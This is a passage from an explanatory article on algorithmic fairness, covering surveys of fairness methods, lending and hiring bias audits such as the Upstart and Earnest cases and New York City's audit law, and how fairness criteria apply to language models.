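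Later surveys support part of this. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Black, Naidu and colleagues mapped fairness methods to the stages of building a system. Most methods dealt with the statistical model, and few with formulating the problem or monitoring the system in use. Black and colleagues suggested that those neglected stages offer less scope for new quantitative results. According to Lenders and Oloo, the share of fairness papers focused on a specific field, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, so most were still generic. Legal scholars were much more likely than computer scientists to write about a specific field.

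The objection from risk distributions differs from the others in being as mathematical as the definitions it criticises. ICML honoured this kind of criticism in 2022, when it gave one of its outstanding-paper awards to "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences". In that paper, Hamed Nilforoshan, Sharad Goel and two colleagues proved that several causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some alternative.

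### Audits, lending and hiring

In practice, auditors seem to compare approval rates more often than error rates. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of Upstart, an American lender whose model used information about applicants' education. Under a 2020 agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP, the law firm Relman Colfax found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It then looked for a less discriminatory model that predicted about as well.

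The investigators set aside the methods in the fairness literature, apparently because using race to adjust a model could break the law. Instead, they tried different combinations of features and measured the gap for each. They found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues argued that tools for tracing a gap to its source would have made the search faster.

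In another case involving education data, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects.

Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no passing score. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

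Error rates are harder to use in hiring and lending, because employers and lenders rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Some lawmakers have tried to require equal error rates anyway. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required them for pretrial risk scores, but it did not pass.

### Language models

The criteria apply to a language model when it makes the kind of decision they were written for. If an employer uses one to choose which applicants to interview, an auditor can compare selection rates as with any other classifier. But when a model drafts a cover letter or explains a diagnosis, it makes no yes-or-no decision, and there is often no correct label to compare its text with.

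In "The Impossibility of Fair LLMs" (2025), Jacy Anthis and colleagues examined several technical approaches to fairness, including group criteria. They concluded that each either doesn't extend logically to general-purpose language models or becomes unmanageable because a developer would have to account for too many groups, traits and uses at once. They recommended judging fairness in particular uses and involving the people affected.

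Researchers at OpenAI tried a narrower test in "First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" (ICLR 2025). They gave ChatGPT the same request under names associated with different sexes or races and used another language model to compare the answers. Fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The test resembles counterfactual fairness but is much simpler, since it changes only the name.
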